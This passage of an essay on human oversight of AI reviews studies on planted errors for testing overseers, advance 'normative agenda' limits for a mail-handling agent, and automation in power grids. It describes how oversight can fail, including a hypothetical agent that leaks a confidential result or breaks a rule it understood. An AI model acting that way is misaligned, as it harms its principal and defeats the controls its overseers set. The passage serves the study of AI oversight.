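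Mitchell and colleagues suggest using the planted errors an overseer misses to decide when that person needs a break or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better. An insurer using this method, for example, would also have to remove every planted error an overseer misses before it affects a customer.

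Dissanayake and colleagues have shown that planted errors can measure oversight of a coding agent, at least in a laboratory. It is less clear that planted errors keep people alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the warning effect of a visible failure seems to wear off quickly.

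Participants also saw how their first three solutions had performed before they began the next three, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The feedback may have helped, but everyone received it, so practice could also explain the improvement.

### Limits set in advance

Even an overseer who does well on such a test may cost too much if many cases need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Over 5,000 cases, that is a difference of 480 reviews, which a buyer who looked only at accuracy would not expect.

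A person can instead decide beforehand what the system may do. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that handles mail for a woman who leads a research group. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she would lose most of its benefit if she approved each reply. If she only looked at overall patterns now and then, the agent might send a confidential result to a journalist before she noticed.

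Baum and colleagues recommend that the overseer write a "normative agenda", a set of rules, constraints and values for the agent, together with conditions under which it must ask the overseer to step in. A researcher's agenda might allow the agent to decline routine invitations, forbid it to send unpublished results outside her group, and require it to hold any message from a journalist until she has read it. Afterwards she inspects the records and revises the agenda.

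A manager can leave more unsaid with a human assistant, who learns the purpose of the work through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues think nobody can rely on an AI agent to do the same. They distinguish reasons close to an action, such as braking for a pedestrian, from more distant ones, such as a passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond well to the first kind and still drive in a way that defeats the passenger's plan, so the agent's agenda has to state the distant reasons.

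Limits set in advance can fail at four stages, which Baum and colleagues call specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The group leader might forget to mention journalists (specification), or the agent might misunderstand what "unpublished" covers (translation). The agent might also break a rule that it has represented correctly (compliance), or the group leader might never read the records (inspection).

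The rules for when to call in the overseer are probably the weakest part of this arrangement. If the agent has to recognise that a message comes from a journalist, the overseer depends on it to detect when it needs help, as Waymo's remote assistants depend on the car. A mail server that blocks all attachments to outside addresses does not rely on the agent's judgment, but it will also block many harmless attachments.

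People also change their minds about what they want once they see what an agent does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists adapting to changing requirements as one benefit of having a person steer an agent as it works. Baum and colleagues accept that limits set in advance complement live oversight but do not replace it. Dhanorkar found that developers already combine the two by restricting an agent beforehand, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the results.

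Baum and colleagues also hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That seems fair when she could choose the limits freely, but it is harsher on a user whose software offers three settings, none of which covers the case that went wrong.

### Automation without a nominal overseer

The other alternative is to have nobody in the role. For some equipment in electricity grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure, saying that nobody is in the role may be the only honest description. A controller that acts every 10 milliseconds would act 155 times in the 1.55 seconds that the pilots in the 1951 report took to begin moving their controls.

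Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match four human roles to different kinds of work in such systems.

| The person's role | Where they recommend it |
|---|---|
| None during routine operation | Balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds |
| Supervisor who can override | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Gatekeeper who must approve | Restoring or rearranging a service, where an error could do major harm |
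| Commander who sets goals and limits | Crises and disaster recovery |

An operator who nominally oversees decisions made in milliseconds does not meet the first of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, because the action is over before she can affect it. Naming her as the overseer would give the company someone to blame without making the grid safer.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI running a power grid copes well with ordinary variation but badly with surprises, including failures that spread from one network to another. They also recommend full automation for stopping some spreading electrical failures, because people are too slow. The two positions are compatible if engineers keep the fast action simple and add safeguards that do not use AI, such as a device that disconnects a line when the current exceeds a fixed limit, regardless of the cause.

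They assign the crisis itself to people, who are better at interpreting unfamiliar events and making moral choices. But they acknowledge that stress narrows people's attention and leads them to misjudge more often, so they want companies to invest in simulations and exercises. Their scheme is conceptual, and they present no data on how well each arrangement performs.

The time available is a good first guide to whether a company should leave the overseer's role empty. Petrov had enough time to doubt the warning of a missile attack, which a fully automatic system would have given him no chance to do. Nobody could do that in a few milliseconds. Where people do have time, a company that finds its overseer ineffective should first try to supply whichever of the four conditions she lacks.

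A system without a real-time overseer still needs the other layers of oversight. Someone has to decide whether the equipment is safe enough to switch on, study its records, and withdraw it if they reveal a problem. A grid company that admits nobody is watching each action has a strong reason to do this work well.
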